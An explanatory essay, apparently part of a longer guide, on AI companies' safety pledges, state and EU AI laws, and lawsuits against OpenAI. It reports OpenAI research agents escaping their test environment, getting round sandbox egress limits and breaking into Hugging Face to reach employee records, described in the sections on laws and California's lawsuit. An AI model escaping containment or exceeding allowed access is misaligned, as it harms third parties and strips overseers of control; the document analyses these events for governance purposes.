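A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Anthropic had broadened this exception in the second version of the policy. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

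#### Smaller changes before 2026

Anthropic had already loosened the policy several times. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before its models reached the level below. In May it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time.

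Anthropic's explanation for the May change was reasonable. The company was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting help with weapons, and a few employees capable of theft hardly affect that risk. But it changed the requirement just before it had to meet it, so it should expect people to doubt the explanation.

#### What replaced the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general promise to pause. The new version promises delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but stronger measures for future models, such as security against theft by governments, became recommendations for the whole industry.

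Anthropic added three things in exchange:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead.
- If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model.

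According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards that the company could relax if rivals were careless, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards that the company will add to if rivals are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

#### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is the collective action problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that nobody would have benefited if the company had stopped training, Futurism reports.

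Anthropic also found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were out by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results were unlikely to persuade them.

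Anthropic's third reason was that its future safeguards would be hard to meet. The research organisation RAND judges that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

GovAI adds a reason that I find more persuasive than the others: the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not noticing danger.

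Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have meant huge expense or a pause, so everyone involved had a motive to read unclear results as reassuring. A policy that attaches such heavy consequences to an honest report could leave the public less well informed than one that promises less.

The old policy worked in one respect. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better filters for dangerous biological requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Requiring the company to meet a standard before launch got results, so it is somewhat regrettable that most of the new goals aren't requirements.

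#### The critics' case

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He still thinks it broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, had rebuked a sceptic and insisted that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger has since argued that he meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move.

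Outsiders understood the promise much the same way. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, described it as a pledge to stop building models the company could not control.

Habryka doesn't want Anthropic to follow the old policy. He considers it unworkable and thinks the company should never have published it, but he also thinks people who break promises should face consequences. The consequence may be that nobody believes the next promise, which would make agreements between rivals harder to reach.

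GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They regret losing the pause as a signal, because a company that stopped selling its best model would cause far more alarm than one that published a worrying report and carried on. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the new reports. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR told TIME that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up.

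Less than nine months after the rewrite removed the promise, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and required at least enough security to stop governments from stealing the weights of such AI. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold, and the public doesn't know how good the company's security is, so nobody can be sure that the old policy would have forced a pause. If it had, keeping the promise might have been very expensive.

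### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI put its own exception in the main text of its Preparedness Framework, which says OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

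OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even when a rival was only about to cross a threshold and did not require Anthropic to remain the safer of the two. But only the footnote required lobbying for regulation.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which could let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards failed against 1% of attacks and a rival's failed against 20%, OpenAI could let its failure rate rise to 15% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. If attackers can already use the rival's model, OpenAI may conclude that its own adds little risk.

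The clause is better than it first looks when two companies both have one. The rival in this example could not use OpenAI's new 15% as an excuse, because OpenAI would still be safer. The two companies therefore wouldn't keep lowering their standards in response to each other. A third company that had promised nothing could still lead both to lower their standards towards its own.

In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. Its framework called for a halt to development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI let work that met its new security requirements continue. This arguably kept the promise, but OpenAI itself had written the requirements that allowed the work to continue.

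### When is a revision a breach?

Companies need to be able to change their promises, or they would soon be following bad ones. Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six because it had learned from experience that the shorter interval produced worse tests. xAI's failure to publish a safety report for Grok 4 was a repairable breach of its commitment to transparency, since nothing it learned between February and July 2025 had made such a report less useful.

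When a company goes back on a promise, it matters whether the company has learned something it didn't know when it made the promise. Finding that the promise is expensive to keep doesn't count, because people want promises for the times when a company would rather do something else.

By this standard, Anthropic's revision was some of each. The company learned that dangerous abilities are hard to measure and that governments were slower to act than it had hoped. But it already knew about competition in 2023, when its first policy included an exception for reckless rivals. Askell and colleagues had described the collective action problem four years earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) nevertheless gives that problem as the reason for the change. The company was probably right to revise the policy and wrong to let people believe for so long that the original was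 firm.

OpenAI's clause is less of a problem for trust, because anyone who read the framework after April 2025 knew that the promise depended on what rivals did. People can decide how much to rely on a conditional promise if they can see the condition, but not if it is in a footnote that a company's own staff seem to forget.

Companies could make their revisions easier to trust by announcing them in advance. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It could instead apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only after six months, so that staff, customers and legislators have time to object while the old promise still applies. A company might then have to follow a bad rule for half a year, but that seems a small drawback compared with letting it withdraw a promise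 without notice.

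## Laws, regulators and courts

The law binds a company more firmly than its own promises, which it can rewrite. It can make developers more careful in two ways. Regulation imposes duties before anyone gets hurt, such as testing a model or publishing a safety plan. Liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm.

Askell and colleagues think regulation and liability law help to explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, but give reasons to expect both to work less well for AI.

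### Why each route may be weak

Regulators know less about a model than its developer does. If they can't tell how risky it is, they may be too strict with safe models and too lenient with dangerous ones. Askell and colleagues add that badly designed rules can increase the danger. AI companies can also relocate fairly easily, so countries might compete for them by loosening regulations.

Liability requires less foresight than regulation because a court looks at something that has already happened, and it leaves the developer free to choose whichever precautions work best. But somebody has to sue and win, which is harder when the victims are not customers. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars because of a possible brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians as well as drivers. A pedestrian would know which car hit her, but people who stop trusting what they read online because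 so much of it is fake can't blame any one company.

Holding a developer liable is harder still when a user directly causes the harm. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company's conduct.

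The most basic problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the developer has $50 billion in assets and insurance, and a safeguard would cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion to society, but it saves the developer only 0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million in expected damages. If victims have a one in five chance of proving their case, the developer's saving falls to $50 million.

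In general, if a safeguard lowers the chance of disaster by *Δp*, victims win with probability *q*, the harm is *H* and the company can pay at most *A*, the safeguard saves the company

*Δp* × *q* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

A developer that cared only about lawsuits would therefore refuse to spend $60 million on a safeguard worth $5 billion. Compulsory insurance would raise *A*, but no insurer could cover a trillion dollars. So liability works better for harms like bad medical advice than for pandemics, where some regulation beforehand seems necessary.

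### Three laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all apply to the most advanced general-purpose models, which they identify mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| | California | New York (as amended) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, defined in much the same way | Providers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties generally start above 10^25 operations |
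| Testing | Assess catastrophic risk as the company's own framework describes | Similar | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce systemic risks |
| Publishing | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Similar | A summary of training data; the code of practice adds a safety framework and a report to the regulator |
| Reporting incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code |
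| Power to stop a release | None | None | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

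California's act makes some public promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them for violating it or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

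The developer still writes the framework, so a company with low standards can comply by describing them accurately. The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine won't do much to deter a company from breaking a promise to pause if pausing would cost it $2 billion.

Legislators in both states tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's law.

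The EU comes closest to the 2019 duties to delay or abandon a model. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the act.

A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model in the EU. But the Commission can now demand information, evaluate the model and require changes. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover, which would be $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion.

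California's reporting rule counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known loss of control so far, physically hurt nobody. It might qualify under a different heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore argue that the act did not require it to report the break-in.

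### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the requirements of California's act and the EU code. Its separate Preparedness Framework covers OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

| Legal duty | OpenAI's practice |
|---|---|
| Identify serious risks | It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
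| Decide whether a risk is acceptable | It sorts abilities into tiers, tests models before deployment and records why it accepts the remaining risk |
| Report on each model | It writes one assessment, which serves as the EU's "Model Report" and California's "Transparency Report" |
| Keep reports up to date | For its most capable models, it considers every six months whether the EU report needs changing |
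| Report incidents | An internal plan covers detection, investigation and deciding whether the law requires a report |
| Make somebody responsible | A US company answers for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland for compliance in the EU |

The law has widened the range of risks OpenAI considers. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, while the legal document starts at 50 deaths. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is not one of the three areas the Preparedness Framework tracks. However, a company can add a risk to its list fairly quickly without being able to measure it. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory, has no capability tiers for it, and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

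The framework also gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company "may" ask outside experts for help, although the EU code generally expects independent evaluation of the riskiest models. The processes apply to models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get round human oversight. It is unclear how much of the framework would have applied to the research models that escaped in July 2026, which OpenAI never intended to release.

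When OpenAI published the framework in May, it listed among its security measures that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limits on outgoing network traffic. Agents were finding ways around such limits that same month. OpenAI may have described its normal settings accurately, but regulators still need to check the controls themselves.

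### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Regulators often need employees to tell them when a company's statements about itself are wrong. California's act forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

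The special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so reckless but legal conduct is harder to report safely. The act also doesn't protect people who go to the press.

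New York's act has no comparable section, so employees there depend on the state's general law. The EU rules that protect whistleblowers in other industries have also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### What the US government can require

No general federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model. Federal agencies can require approval for particular uses. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI systems that diagnose disease before companies may sell them. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, but usually only after the deception.

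For frontier models, the government has mostly relied on cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a testing body in the Commerce Department access to major new models before and after release. The body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot block a release. When the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to trusted partners first, it made a request, according to Stan.

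Such a request can still be hard to refuse. A company that wants government contracts, export licences and a friendly administration has good reasons to agree, and the public may never learn what would have happened if it had refused. A published legal power would at least have limits that the company could ask a court to enforce.

The government can also sometimes issue orders. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on their largest training runs and share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off two models worldwide after the government barred foreign nationals from using them. Restricting who may use a model can therefore stop a release almost completely, even if nobody designed the restriction as a safety test.

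#### Overriding state law

The Trump administration has tried to replace state AI laws with a lighter national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws.

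An executive order cannot overturn a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. OpenAI's legal framework, published in May 2026, still treated California's act as binding.

Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow 50 different sets of rules, but it is less convincing against California and New York, whose acts are now so similar that one set of documents could satisfy most of both. If Congress forbade state rules without replacing them, the country would go back to relying on companies' voluntary promises.

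### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident in August 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI the next month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The state makes two main claims, as Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, explains:

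- **Public nuisance.** OpenAI endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.
- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI misled users and the public about its testing. California's Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices as well as unfair ones.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites these older laws on its title page rather than the new AI act. One advantage of these laws here is that neither depends on whether the incident meets the act's narrow definition.

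Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc reports that some agents allegedly reached other organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses.

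These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's own account confirms that staff saw warning signs and restarted the hacking tests anyway, but the claim that an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety caused the attack is much harder to prove. OpenAI found out days late that it had lost control, though accounts differ on how. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. According to other accounts, OpenAI learned of it from an alarm in its own monitoring on 19 July.

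OpenAI has publicly replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman adds that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

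Common practice is not a complete defence in American law, so a developer cannot rely entirely on the fact that other laboratories, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. The judge reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a negligence case, and California is suing for nuisance and deception, but the reasoning is relevant to any norm of responsible development. A court can more easily call a developer careless for not isolating its models properly if most others do, but it may still find that all developers should, even if none do.

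#### What the state could win

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. The size of the fine depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents, the fine would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, but it would be $2.5 billion if the court counted each of a million misled customers.

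The court order could matter more than the money, because a judge could require particular safeguards before OpenAI tested dangerous models again. That would give California a power over development that its AI act doesn't contain. But judges are not experts in isolating AI agents, and an order that lists today's safeguards could soon be out of date.

The nuisance claim is uncertain too. A California appeals court recently refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Bonta's position is stronger in some ways, since he represents the whole state and a break-in is easier to trace to a company than a teenager's depression is. He still has to show a continuing danger to the public, and OpenAI will presumably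 point to the fixes it has made since July.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They claim that GPT-4o was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent, failed to warn users of the danger, and broke the Unfair Competition Law. They later added an allegation that the company had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm.

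The family alleges that OpenAI moved its May 2024 launch forward to beat a Google announcement by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI staff gave the Washington Post a similar account in 2024, though the company denied cutting corners.

The family must show both that OpenAI rushed the tests and that this contributed to Adam's death. GPT-4o had been public for eleven months when he died, and OpenAI had updated it several times, so the company could argue that a test in May 2024 would have changed nothing. The family can reply that proper testing would have involved long conversations, in which the model's safeguards worked less well. The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, which would mean that the company had evidence of a risk to Adam in particular.

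OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it did not cause his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid discussing self-harm in this way and require parental consent for minors. The last argument seems weak as a matter of responsibility, whatever its legal force. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users should expect some of them to be unhappy teenagers who haven't read the terms.

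#### Where the case stands

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate the case with others against OpenAI and put them all on hold until a trial judge took over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all twelve cases as wrongful death suits, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists wrongful death claims in only five of the eight cases discussed in the request to coordinate them. Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically, for example by reinforcing delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

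By August the cases had a new judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Families were still pursuing their claims on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described a father from Lebanon who had joined the litigation after his 15-year-old son died. No court has yet found that GPT-4o was defective or that OpenAI tested it carelessly.

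More than two and a half years after GPT-4o's launch, the courts have not decided whether its testing was adequate, and OpenAI has moved on to much more capable models. But a lawsuit can influence a company before a court rules. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, though it was also facing a lot of bad publicity, so the suit may not have been the only reason.

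On 14 October 2026, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them to the states' earlier claims against Meta. According to Boone, the states say ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity by a user who later carried out a school shooting (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

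### Should developers need a licence?

A drug company in the United States may not sell a new drug until it has shown the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962. The process has several steps:

1. The company tests the drug in laboratories and on animals.
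2. It asks to begin human trials. It may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
3. It tries the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then often thousands.
4. The FDA reviews the results and decides whether to approve the drug.
5. The company keeps reporting side effects after the drug goes on sale, and the FDA can withdraw it.

The most important difference between drug and AI regulation is that a drug with uncertain results stays off the market, while California's act allows a developer to release a model with uncertain results as long as the developer follows its own framework and describes its assessment honestly. The drug rule is closer to the 2019 definition, which requires adequate evidence as well as tolerable risk.

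Drugs are also easier to test than AI models. A trial can measure what happens to the people who take a drug, whereas a chatbot might mostly endanger people who never use it, through a rare attack that no trial would include. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to ban every powerful model or accept much weaker proof than drug regulators do. It could more reasonably require the developer to present a convincing safety case and answer the regulator's objections.

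#### Would it be too slow?

An FDA review normally takes about ten months, on top of years of trials. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR has estimated, a model held back for ten months would compete with models that could handle tasks almost six times as long. Such reviews would also delay useful models, including those that could help find new medicines. Regulators also tend to be too cautious, because the public blames them more for allowing a disaster than for delaying a benefit.

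These objections are strong against copying the whole process, but much weaker against copying only the step before human trials, where the company may go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator objects. OpenAI chose to wait 27 days between announcing that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities and releasing it, so a delay of that length is manageable. A regulator could use the time to examine the safety case and run its own tests, and would need longer only if it found something serious.

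Frequent updates are another difficulty, since a developer may change a model every few weeks. The FDA partly addresses this for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers get advance approval for a plan that describes what they will change and how they will test the changes. A manufacturer needs a new review only if it goes beyond the plan.

A waiting period before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. To prevent a similar attack, the regulator would have to inspect the test environment before a developer ran dangerous models in it. Inspectors do similar checks in other industries that work with dangerous materials, and they wouldn't need to predict everything a model might do.

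#### Would it protect the biggest companies?

Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Large companies might therefore welcome a licence that keeps competitors out, and they would have the money to lobby for rules that suit them.

California applies most of its duties for AI developers only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a small company can build a powerful model and release its weights publicly. It would be better to base the duties on what a model can do and to reduce the cost for small developers, for example with publicly funded testing. The FDA similarly waives the fee for a small company's first drug application.

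Large companies would probably keep some advantage. That seems acceptable for the few models that could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, because a small company's model would be just as dangerous. The danger from those few models would be a poor reason to make every start-up with a chatbot apply for a licence.
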